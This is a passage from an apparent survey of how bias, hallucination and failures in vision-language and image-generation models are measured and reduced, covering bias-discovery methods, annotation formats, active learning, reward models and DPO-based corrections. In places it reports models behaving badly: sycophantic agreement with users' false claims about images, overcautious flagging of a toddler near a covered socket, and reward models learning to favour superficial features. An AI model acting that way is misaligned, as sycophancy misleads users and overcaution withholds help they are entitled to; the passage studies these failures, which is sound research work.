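The language model proposes biases from the caption, so it can miss patterns that appear only in the pictures. *MineTheGap* (2025) instead searches for prompts that lead to biased pictures. For one such prompt, a hedgehog in a rattan basket, *OpenBias* considered the type of animal and the basket's material, but reasonably dropped both because the caption already specified them, which left it with no biases to measure.

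*AutoDebias* (2025) reports that its own VLM-based method correctly detected 91.6% of biases, compared with 31.1% for *OpenBias*. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the benchmark includes details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos that *OpenBias* was not designed to detect. Human annotators had also removed ambiguous images.

Checking one generator does not cover the versions derived from it, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts about 56,000 text-to-image models. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared public models on how unevenly they distribute their output, how much they add that is not in the prompt, and how much of the prompt they leave out. It found a trade-off between artistic style and perceived bias.

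For image classifiers, errors can suggest the biases. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, present Bias-to-Text, which needs labelled images but no language model to propose anything. It captions the images of a class that the classifier got wrong, extracts common keywords, and gives each keyword a the score

$$s(a) = \operatorname{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \operatorname{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}),$$

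where sim is the average CLIP similarity between the keyword and a group of images. "Bird" scores close to zero for a class of waterbirds because it fits both groups, while "bamboo" scores high because it mostly fits the errors.

The method returned the keyword "man" for blond people whom a hair-colour classifier had labelled as not blond. Among household objects from countries with different incomes, it returned "cave" for wardrobes and "fire" for stoves, because the classifier failed on dark rooms and traditional stoves in poorer countries. It also returned "flower" for ants mistaken for bees. The hair-colour and household-object results raise questions of fairness, while the ant result is an ordinary error slice.

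Kim and colleagues support the score by reporting a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it looks because their accuracy measure is also based on how CLIP similarities differ between images the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, so the two were very likely to correlate. Better evidence comes from two datasets with known biases, where the keywords identified the affected images far more reliably than Domino or the linear method of Jain, Lawrence and colleagues. In *Classifier-to-Bias*, Guimard (2025) tries to do the task without labelled data.

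*DeepBias* (2026) adapts its questions to probe question-answering VLMs in more depth. On the original questions, the small, older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96.9%, higher than GPT-5.5, so those questions may no longer measure much. The models ranked quite differently on the new questions. *DeepBias* presents the new ranking as more reasonable, but the change alone does not show which ranking is right.

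### Group labels inferred from faces

Most of these measurements depend on a program or a person assigning people to groups by their looks, which is unreliable. When *OpenBias* checked its VLM against FairFace, a face classifier, the two agreed on race in only 55.9% of cases. Some of the disagreement may be due to errors by FairFace.

Ratings of stereotypes have a similar problem. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) compared two VLM judges with human raters on 100 cases, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped picture. Qwen3-VL ranked the two pictures in the opposite order from the human raters in 12 cases, and Gemma-4 did so in 16. The judges' scores were nearly twice as far from the human average for religion as for gender.

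Labelling errors can make a generator look more or less biased than it is. If a generator draws 90% men and a classifier mislabels one person in five at random, the measured share of men is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If the classifier mostly mistakes women for men, a generator that draws equal numbers will appear to favour men.

One reply is that a person in a generated picture has no identity that a label could get wrong, and that perceived gender is the right thing to measure because stereotypes work through what viewers see. This is convincing for generated pictures but less so for photographs of real people. Howard and colleagues therefore refer to perceived gender and race throughout.

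Counterfactual sets reduce the problem because the caption specifies the group before the image is generated. In a manual check of 100 sets, 97.5% of the images matched their captions. But a filter had already removed sets in which CLIP could not recognise the intended groups, so the remaining images probably show unusually obvious members of each group.

A tester can also estimate the classifier's error rates on a sample labelled by people and use them to correct the shares, as with any other judge. This correction doesn't help where the categories don't fit. *SocialCounterfactuals* uses two genders and six races, and acknowledges that not everyone regards these as discrete categories.

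### When knowledge overrides the picture

Researchers also call a VLM biased when it gives the usual answer instead of the one visible in the image. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a star to national flags, then asked five VLMs to count. All five had answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered images, they were right 17.05% of the time on average, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual one. Yes/no questions about optical illusions raised the 17.05% average, although the models did no better than guessing on them. The models averaged 11.4% on the other six tasks and 2.1% on animals' legs.

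Unlike with social bias, the picture here contains the right answer, so each output is either right or wrong and the tester needs no pairs or reference shares. The prior knowledge is also useful, since nearly every real dog has four legs. A default about who is a nurse may be statistically accurate too, but it isn't reliable evidence about the person in the picture and can harm them. The two problems overlap when a VLM describes a visibly male nurse as "she".

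A model can miscount an animal's legs even when its vision encoder captures the difference. A linear readout of the vision encoder in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy, while the full model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The full model's accuracy rose only to 65.5% when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, which suggests that it also counts badly when no prior knowledge interferes. For the five larger VLMs, removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38%. Telling them to rely only on what is visible added less than two points.

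Newer models have improved unevenly. GPT-5 scored 30.7% on the same benchmark, largely because it got 84.7% of the questions about chess pieces right, but it scored only 4.8% on animals. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 4.6% on animals, where 94.1% of its answers gave the usual number of legs, and 22.9% on flags.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) built a broader test of 554 image pairs and gave it to 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for people. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. The models' averages are higher than in the earlier benchmark, but this does not show progress because the images are different.

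In 77% of the errors on altered images, the model gave the usual count. The questions had three wrong options, so random errors would have produced that count about a third of the time. Models gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64 to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra part (22 to 36%).

Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning in the main test, but switching it on for four open models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points across all 16 models and had little effect on ordinary images. This suggests that models can be corrected without losing useful knowledge, although the warning fixed only a small part of the problem.

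### Agreeing, refusing and complying

A VLM is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's false claim about an image. To measure this, a tester asks a neutral question and then repeats it with a false claim added. Only questions the model answered correctly the first time should count, because a model that cannot read the image has no basis for disagreeing. If the model got 80 of 100 questions right and then changed 12 of those answers to match the claim, its sycophancy rate is 12/80, or 15%.

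*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* scores how well VLMs resist misleading prompts about scientific figures, with 1 as the best score. Gemini scored 0.93 when GPT-4o wrote the prompts and 0.91 when Mistral Large 3 did, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.80 and 0.86 respectively. Gemini ranked above GPT-5.2 both times, but the exact scores are uncertain because the test used only 50 figures. Phi-4 came last with both sets of prompts, but it also answered only 8.6% of the ordinary questions about the figures correctly, so its low rank may reflect poor figure reading more than sycophancy.

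A test that contains only false claims also rewards a model for ignoring the user. Vo, Dang and colleagues gave two models correctly labelled examples of normal and altered animals, along with a truthful hint that the animal they were asked about had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, and it disputed the correct labels in some responses. A model that behaves this way could score well on resisting false claims without looking at the image more carefully. Tests should therefore include true claims as well. False claims should also contradict the usual answer, since a VLM that agrees that a five-legged dog has four legs may be relying on prior knowledge rather than deferring to the user.

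A model can err by refusing harmless requests or by complying with harmful ones, and measuring only one of these errors can mislead. For example, a model that refuses everything never helps with anything harmful. With images, the judge has to consider the picture and the text together, because "Can I eat this?" needs a different answer for a button mushroom than for a death cap. Unlike in the test for social bias, the model fails on such a pair if its answer stays the same. A model can also be over-cautious without refusing. In REVELIO's household tests, VLMs labelled a toddler near a covered socket a risk.

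Suppose model A refuses 2% of harmless requests and complies with 10% of harmful ones, while model B refuses 20% and complies with 1%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests A wrongly refuses 1,998 and helps with 10 harmful ones. B wrongly refuses 19,980 and helps with one. B therefore wrongly refuses about 2,000 more requests for each harmful response it avoids. That may be far too many if the harm is a rude caption, but acceptable if it is serious injury.

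## What people are asked and how a few answers are used

A person has to decide whether avoiding one harmful response justifies 2,000 needless refusals. People also make more routine judgements, such as whether a picture shows three cups or four. A project that can collect only a few hundred answers has to consider how much information each kind of answer provides, how long it takes to give, and how often people get it wrong.

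### Six kinds of answer

If a person picks one of N equally likely options, the answer carries log₂ N bits of information. A comparison of two outputs therefore carries at most 1 bit. A choice among the 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation in Sagar and colleagues' classifier tests carries at most about 7 bits.

| What the person does | What the system learns | Upper limit | Main cost | Common mistake |
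|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses which of 125 failures matters | What to repair | 7 bits | Reading a summary and some examples | Trusting a summary that omits failures |
| Names a pattern | A hypothesis to test | No fixed limit | Minutes of study per group | Describing what the images share, not what causes the errors |
| Labels an image pass, fail or off-topic | A verdict on one case | 1.6 bits | Seconds | Overlooking a detail |
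| Rates an output from 1 to 5 | How good it is overall | 2.3 bits | Seconds | Using the scale differently from other raters |
| Compares two outputs | Which is better, but not whether either is acceptable | 1 bit | Looking at two outputs | Guessing when they are nearly equal |
| Corrects one word in a 50-word answer | Where the error is and what would be right | 5.6 bits for the position alone | Close reading and writing | Leaving other errors in place |

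These limits assume that all answers are equally likely and that people never err. If a rater picks the better output with probability p, the limit for a comparison falls to

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At p = 0.75 this is 0.19 bits, so it takes at least five such comparisons to match one from a perfectly reliable rater.

The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure how useful it is. A correction to a 50-word description shows which words were wrong, while a low rating doesn't, so some training methods use corrections of individual segments.

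The form of the question can change which model looks best. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected about 100,000 judgements on pictures from four image generators. Annotators rated each picture on a scale, judged the prompt word by word, answered questions about each part of the prompt, or chose between two pictures. On one set of prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the second-highest average in the word-by-word judgements (0.86 out of 1) but the lowest in the question answers (0.76).

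Agreement between annotators also depended on what they were asked to do. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.66 to 0.82 for word-by-word judgements, 0.57 to 0.75 for questions, and 0.36 to 0.78 for ratings. When annotators chose between two pictures, it averaged only 0.45 and 0.49 on the two sets of prompts, perhaps partly because many pairs were nearly equal in quality.

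In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long people take to answer different kinds of questions. Their program learned to tell words with positive connotations from words with negative ones. It could have people label a single word, pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, or rank four words and mark where the negative ones begin. The last column is the time per answer multiplied by the number of answers.

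| Question | Upper limit | Time per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

The paper gives 4.3 bits for the ranking, but its formula, log₂ 5!, gives 6.9. Ranking needed 85% fewer answers than labelling, but took slightly longer overall than picking one word. The paper estimates that ranking ten words at a time is the most efficient and cuts the total time by more than 57% compared with labelling. People may find ten pictures harder to rank than ten words, and the team did not time anyone on images. The team also ran the method on more than 20,000 landscape photographs, where ranking four at a time reached 63% accuracy with 84% fewer questions than labelling. In both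 tests, the program drew its answers at random from scores people had given earlier, so there were no live participants who could get tired or misread a question.

### A search that a person steers

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, which combines several of these kinds of feedback. The user names groups of images, labels a few of the images and decides where to look next.

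1. The user describes a group, such as "stop sign". The program retrieves the images whose CLIP embeddings lie closest to the description from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with captions.
2. The target model processes the images, and the user marks some of its outputs as pass, fail or off-topic.
3. The program averages the embeddings of up to three labelled images, with random weights and a preference for failures. It blends the result with the embedding of the description and retrieves images close to the blend.
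4. A small classifier, which trains on the user's labels in less than a second, puts the likely failures at the top of the list. The user confirms or corrects its guesses.
5. When a group has produced enough failures, GPT-3 suggests new ones, taking its cue from the groups with the highest failure rates. The user chooses which to explore.

If q_t is the embedding of the description, q_i that of the labelled images and α the angle between them, the blend in step 3 is

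$$q = \frac{q_t\,\sin(u\alpha) + q_i\,\sin(\alpha - u\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}.$$

The program draws a number u at random between 0 and 1. When u is near 1, the program follows the user's words, and when u is near 0, it looks for more images like the known failures.

Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning each tested an image classifier, Google's commercial object detector or a captioning model. They worked for 15 to 20 minutes with the full testing system and for the same time with a version that only searched by description. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full system. Twenty-eight people found at least one group with 8 to 10 failures using the full system, compared with 16 using the simpler version. Twelve found two or more such groups with the full system, compared with one using the simpler version.

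The classifier mistook bananas on a kitchen counter for a microwave and witches' brooms for a cauldron. The detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow, and the captioning model did not recognise oven mitts. The users judged for themselves what counted as a failure. Only the full system marked likely failures in advance, so some of its lead could come from users accepting its suggestions too readily.

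Gao and colleagues then compared the users' groups with those from Domino, the clustering method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, by testing the classifier on new images from both. The classifier failed on 28.5% of images in the users' groups and on 7 to 9% in Domino's, compared with 1.3% for plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". The comparison favoured the users in one respect, because they could search five billion images, while Domino had only a validation set on which the classifier made few mistakes.

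To repair the failures, the team fine-tuned the classifier on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 groups. Accuracy on other images from these groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and overall accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. However, fine-tuning on 600 ordinary images of the same objects, such as bananas and brooms, also raised accuracy on the groups, to 82.5%. About half of the improvement therefore came from training on more images of these objects, and the rest came from choosing images from the failing groups.

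A pass or fail judgment was enough for this repair because the user had searched for bananas and already knew the right label. Repairing a captioning model would require someone to write the correct caption for each failure, and repairing a detector would require someone to draw the correct box.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

AdaVision's users could immediately check a suspected failure by retrieving more images. With most clustering methods, a person sees a fixed group of errors and has to describe what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often these descriptions are correct in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*

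In one study, 15 computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs. The researchers had marked every photograph in which a model had failed to detect an object such as a train or a giraffe. The groups came from one of two clustering methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of errors. Each student wrote 12 hypotheses about where the model does badly, which took 30 to 55 minutes in total, or roughly three to five minutes each. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of that object in general.

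| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The percentages leave out 44 of the 180 hypotheses, for which the researchers could not find 15 matching photographs. These may include descriptions of rare situations, where a model is especially likely to fail.

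Surprisingly, a hypothesis that fitted nearly all the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two clustering methods. The methods look for errors, so they may, for example, pick the few photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. The photographs would then match the hypothesis even if the model has no particular trouble with broccoli on pizza.

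People also explain the same group differently. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups from the clustering methods. They gave three different explanations for 30% of them. Even a pattern that seems obvious when someone describes it therefore needs a test on new images before anyone spends money on a repair.

Domino did much better in the student study than in the comparison with AdaVision. One likely reason is that students wrote the descriptions. In the AdaVision comparison, a program wrote them, and one version produced nonsense or left out the object in over 60% of cases. The model in the student study was also weaker, which gave Domino more errors to group.

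### Choosing what to ask

The simplest rule is to ask about the cases on which the current model is least certain. But a case can be uncertain because people themselves disagree about it, in which case another answer will not settle much. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues deal with this by using a committee. They draw N classifiers that are all plausible given the answers so far, and look for the question S with the highest value of

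$$H\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} p_n(o \mid S)\right] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H\left[p_n(o \mid S)\right],$$

where pₙ(o | S) is the probability that classifier n gives to answer o, and H is the entropy in bits.

Suppose that two classifiers both give a picture a 50% chance that a person will call it attractive. The entropy of their average prediction and the average entropy of their individual predictions are both 1 bit, so the question scores 0. If one classifier gives 90% and the other 10%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each individual prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The question then scores the difference, 0.53 bits, and the answer will help show which classifier is wrong.

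Asking only the highest-scoring questions can produce a hundred versions of the same one. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, therefore include diversity. They score a pair of images x and x′ for a prompt c by

$$|r(c,x) - r(c,x')| + \alpha\,Q(c) + \gamma\log\lVert c - c_{\text{near}}\rVert,$$

where r is a model's estimate of how much people like an image, Q a language model's score for the quality of the prompt, and c_near a nearby prompt in embedding space. The last term favours prompts that are unlike the others, and the constants α and γ set the weights.

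None of these rules accounts for how serious a failure is. Suppose one answer has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake that does 1 unit of harm, and another has a 5% chance of exposing a mistake that does 100. The second answer is worth 5 units on average, compared with 0.5 for the first, even though the first question is far more uncertain. Someone has to judge how harmful each mistake would be, and AdaVision leaves this to the user, who chooses which groups are important enough to explore.

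### How many labels selection saves

Recent experiments on preferences between images saved computing but not human labeling. Yang and colleagues used less than 0.5% of a large collection of people's choices between images, and raters preferred the resulting model 17% more than one fine-tuned on the full collection. However, the model that supplied r had learned from the full collection, so people still had to label all of it.

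*SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) selects prompts before the generator draws any pictures. As in GRPO, the generator learns nothing from a prompt whose pictures all score the same. After each round of training, the method records how strongly each prompt changed the generator, measured by the size of the gradient. A small text model then predicts this effect for untried prompts. With this method, Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed about 44% of the training rounds to match the final score from randomly selected prompts. A program judged the pictures. If people had judged them instead, they might have needed to judge less than half as many as with random selection, but they would have been less consistent than the program.

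*DA-DPO* (2026) uses several VLMs to estimate the difficulty of preference pairs that already have labels, and gives the harder pairs more weight in training. *Towards Multimodal Active Learning* (2025) selects images or texts for people to match with each other, first for coverage and then for uncertainty. It does not deal with preferences.

The clearest reports of needing fewer labels come from work on text models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports similar or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. Not all such experiments ask people for new labels. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), a model trained on earlier human choices labels the new answers, because asking people in every round would have cost too much.

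A reduction in the number of labels needed, measured with artificial labels, may disappear when people give the answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mostly uses perfectly consistent artificial labels for simulated control tasks. In its test with real labels from a crowd of annotators, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. No method learned these preferences well, so the test does not rule out a benefit with better data.

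Researchers also disagree about which pairs to ask about. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Yang and colleagues also avoid near-ties, because another annotator might well choose the other image. Answers about near-ties show precisely where a preference changes if people answer consistently, but are otherwise little better than random. Pairs with a clear difference are easy to label and give a generator a good example to learn from, but they teach a scoring model little if it could have predicted the answer.

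### Making a few answers go further

Every method in this field applies each human answer to many cases that no person reviews. If 100 labels determine what happens to 100,000 images, each label covers an average of 1,000 images, and a wrong label can worsen the results as much as a correct one improves them.

In AdaVision, if a user wrongly marks an output as a failure, the program retrieves similar images and a small classifier ranks them first. The user sees these images and can notice the mistake, which limits the damage.

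A reward model, which learns from human choices to score new outputs, hides its mistakes better. Most assume that a person prefers output a to output b with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}},$$

and adjust the scores r until these probabilities fit the choices. If annotators tend to choose the sharper of two pictures even when it shows the wrong number of cups, the model will learn to reward sharpness. A generator that trains on its scores will then draw sharp pictures with the wrong number of cups.

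Reward models can also learn without human choices. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains only a few thousand parameters on top of an existing model and reports beating GPT-4o by 6.6 points on a benchmark for judging VLM answers. According to the paper, the choice of training pairs determines which reward the model learns. Unlabelled pairs may train it to score answers higher when they match the image, but they don't show what mix of genders people want a generator to draw.

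People who use an AI judge write instructions for it instead of labelling examples. One questionable rule, such as REVELIO's rule that a covered electrical socket is safe, therefore affects every case it applies to.

One safeguard is to pass doubtful cases to a better judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a stronger AI model as the judge, but a person could take its place. *CoAct* (2026) divides the labeling from the start, combining outside labels for a few selected pairs with labels the model generates itself. But a reward model that has learned to overrate sharp pictures will be confident about them, so those cases won't reach the better judge. Testers should therefore keep part of the budget for randomly drawn cases. If a person checks 60 random verdicts and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 5%, since a higher rate would produce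 a sample with no mistakes less than 5% of the time.

### Whose judgement counts

If two people count different numbers of cups in a picture, they can look again and find who miscounted, but people often still disagree about whether a picture is demeaning after looking carefully.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated safety checks of generated images by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that other groups marked as safe. Women flagged more images than men did for every type of harm, including most of the images that men flagged. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), experts judged some violent images unsafe that a diverse group of raters considered safe.

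A majority vote can hide such differences. Suppose that 20% of all people find a picture demeaning, but 80% of the group it depicts do. A majority of a panel of five random people will flag it only about 6% of the time, while a majority of five people from that group will flag it about 94% of the time. Adding more random people would make the first panel even less likely to flag it. The tester has to decide whose view should count, and when a picture demeans a particular group, there is a good case for giving its members more than their proportional share of the votes.

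Another option is to keep annotators' disagreement in the data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models for text on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, and has them predict both an average and a spread. A tester could use the spread to find contested outputs and ask more people about them.

Common ways of reducing the number of labels needed avoid or discard cases where people disagree. The committee rule steers away from questions on which people's answers vary, and Yang and colleagues remove pairs on which annotators might differ. Wiles and colleagues raised agreement on choices between two pictures from 0.49 to 0.54 on one set of prompts by keeping only the prompts that annotators judged consistently, but they warn that this can discard meaningful prompts. The problem is harder to notice with very few answers, because if one person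 labels everything, the data contain no disagreement between people.

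## Training on small sets of human corrections and preferences

A developer can train the target model on these answers, whoever gives them. For VLMs, most of this training targets hallucination, in which the model describes something that is not in the image, such as pedestrians on an empty street. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists human-labelled training sets ranging from 1,400 to 120,000 examples. Training on the smallest set produced one of the largest reductions in hallucination, but only part of that reduction came from the set's labels.

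### How a preference pair changes the weights

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages: developers first train a reward model on people's choices, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the target model's answers. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced a simpler method for language models, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It trains on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same input, one of them marked as better. For each pair, training lowers the loss

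$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here x is the image together with the question, y_w is the preferred answer, and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant.

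Reward models use the same formula for the probability that a person prefers one output to another, but with a different score. Here, the score of an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the frozen copy. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy because smaller changes in probability are enough to lower the loss.

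Suppose a picture shows four cups. The preferred answer is "There are four cups" and the rejected one is "There are five cups". Before training, the model gives them log-probabilities of −8.0 and −7.0, so the wrong answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the right one. Both ratios in the formula are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After some training, the log-probabilities are −7.2 and −9.2, so the right answer is about 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one. With β = 0.5, the value inside σ is 0.5 × (0.8 + 2.2) = 1.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.20.

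However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the log-probabilities had instead fallen to −9.0 and −11.0, the value inside σ would again be 0.5 × (−1 + 4) = 1.5, even though the right answer would be less likely than before training. The lost probability would have gone to other answers, perhaps to "There are some cups". DPO can therefore teach a model to be vague even if nobody marked a vague answer as better.

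### Rewriting only the wrong words

People often find it hard to choose between two long descriptions of a picture. If one misreads a clock and the other invents a chair, annotators may disagree about which is better, and their choice does not provide the correct time. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rewrite only the hallucinated parts of a single answer. The original answer becomes the rejected response, y_l, and the corrected one becomes the preferred response, y_w.

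They collected 1,400 of these corrections to answers from Muffin, a VLM built on a language model with 13 billion parameters. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%.

Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. The team's variant, dense DPO, gives more weight to the ones that the annotator changed:

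$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right].$$

The set y_u contains the unchanged tokens, and y_c contains the changed ones. The term p(yᵢ | x, y_<i) is the probability of token yᵢ given the input and the tokens before it, and N = |y_u| + γ|y_c| prevents longer answers from getting higher scores. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5. If 10 of an answer's 60 tokens changed, those 10 carry half of the total weight instead of a sixth.

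### Checking the 34.8%

According to the paper's abstract, the 1,400 annotations reduced Muffin's hallucination rate by 34.8%, but this figure covers only hallucinated objects. People checked the answers to 146 questions, and the number with a hallucinated object fell from 49 (33.6%) to 32 (21.9%). The rate for all types of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative fall of 25.7%.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images with human answers. This step alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, which was half of the total improvement. The rate for objects stayed at 34.3%, so the improvement on objects does seem to come from the corrections. But the full result relied on more than 1,400 human labels, since it also used the answers in VQAv2.

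Plain DPO did slightly worse than the dense variant on the same corrections, with an overall rate of 57.5% instead of 55.5%, a difference of three answers. It did equally well on objects, worse on positions and better on numbers. The overall difference is probably small partly because the two answers in a pair are identical up to the first correction. The tokens before that point have the same probabilities in both answers and cancel out of the plain DPO loss, so the corrections already direct training towards the errors without extra weighting.

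An automatic test on 300 images showed a larger effect. The share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, and the share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. Shorter answers alone could explain the first drop but not the second. The answers may still have lost some substance. Compared with Muffin, the model's GPT-4 grade fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning, but rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation.

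The team also tested whether models systematically hallucinate objects that fit the scene, such as a person on a street. They took ten typical objects for each of four kinds of scene and compared how often a model hallucinated them in that scene and across all images. The rate was higher in the typical scene by an average of 1.7 percentage points for the corrected model and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. The paper concludes that the corrected model resists this failure best, but the relative increase was a little over 40% for both models. Although the corrected model hallucinates these objects much less often everywhere, it is still more likely to do so in scenes where they are typical.

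### Corrections compared with rankings

A natural comparison is LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues built earlier in 2023 with the two-stage method. Their crowdworkers chose the better of two answers 10,000 times. On the 146 questions, LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated in 72.6% of its answers, compared with 55.5% for the model trained on 1,400 corrections. This difference is only weak evidence about the effect of corrections, because the two projects started from different VLMs and used different training methods, and LLaVA-RLHF also trained on 122,000 instruction examples and 72,000 examples with added factual descriptions.

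Yu and colleagues also trained on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's rankings that concern hallucination, in place of their own corrections. The hallucination rate fell faster with corrections, and 200 corrections brought it to about the same level as roughly ten times as many rankings.

They explain this by dividing the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts: the behaviour people prefer, superficial features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. When two separately written 60-word answers differ almost everywhere, the model needs many examples to learn that the rejected one was worse because it mentioned a chair that isn't in the image, not because its opening sentence was longer. A correction leaves the rest of the wording unchanged, so the two versions differ mainly in the behaviour people prefer. It also supplies the right answer, which marking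 the error alone would not.

This explanation is convincing, but the swap changed more than the type of feedback:

- The corrections fixed Muffin's own mistakes, while the rankings compared answers from a version of LLaVA. When the team trained LLaVA on the corrections to Muffin's answers, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.
- Different people annotated the two sets under different instructions. The team that wrote the definition of hallucination for the corrections also wrote it for the test.
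- Separately written answers can differ in length, and a model may learn to prefer longer or shorter ones. A corrected answer is usually about as long as the original, so part of the advantage may come from equal length rather than from locating the error.
- The comparison counts labels, not hours. Rewriting two or three segments takes longer than choosing between two answers.

A cleaner experiment would randomly split annotators into two groups, give both the same model answers and the same number of hours, and have one group correct the answers while the other ranks them.

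### Preferences that ignore the image

Superficial differences cause a further problem in VLMs, because a model can often learn which answer people prefer without using the image. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small VLM, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 AI-labelled preference pairs, then repeated the training without the images. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

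Their remedy adds pairs in which only the image differs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, q)}\right).$$

Here q is the question, m_w the original image and m_l a random crop of less than 20% of it. Both sides use the same answer, so the model can lower this loss only by using the image. Using unrelated images as m_l worked much less well, probably because they are too easy to tell apart from the original.

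A second addition deals with the problem in the cup example, where the right answer became less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \delta\right).$$

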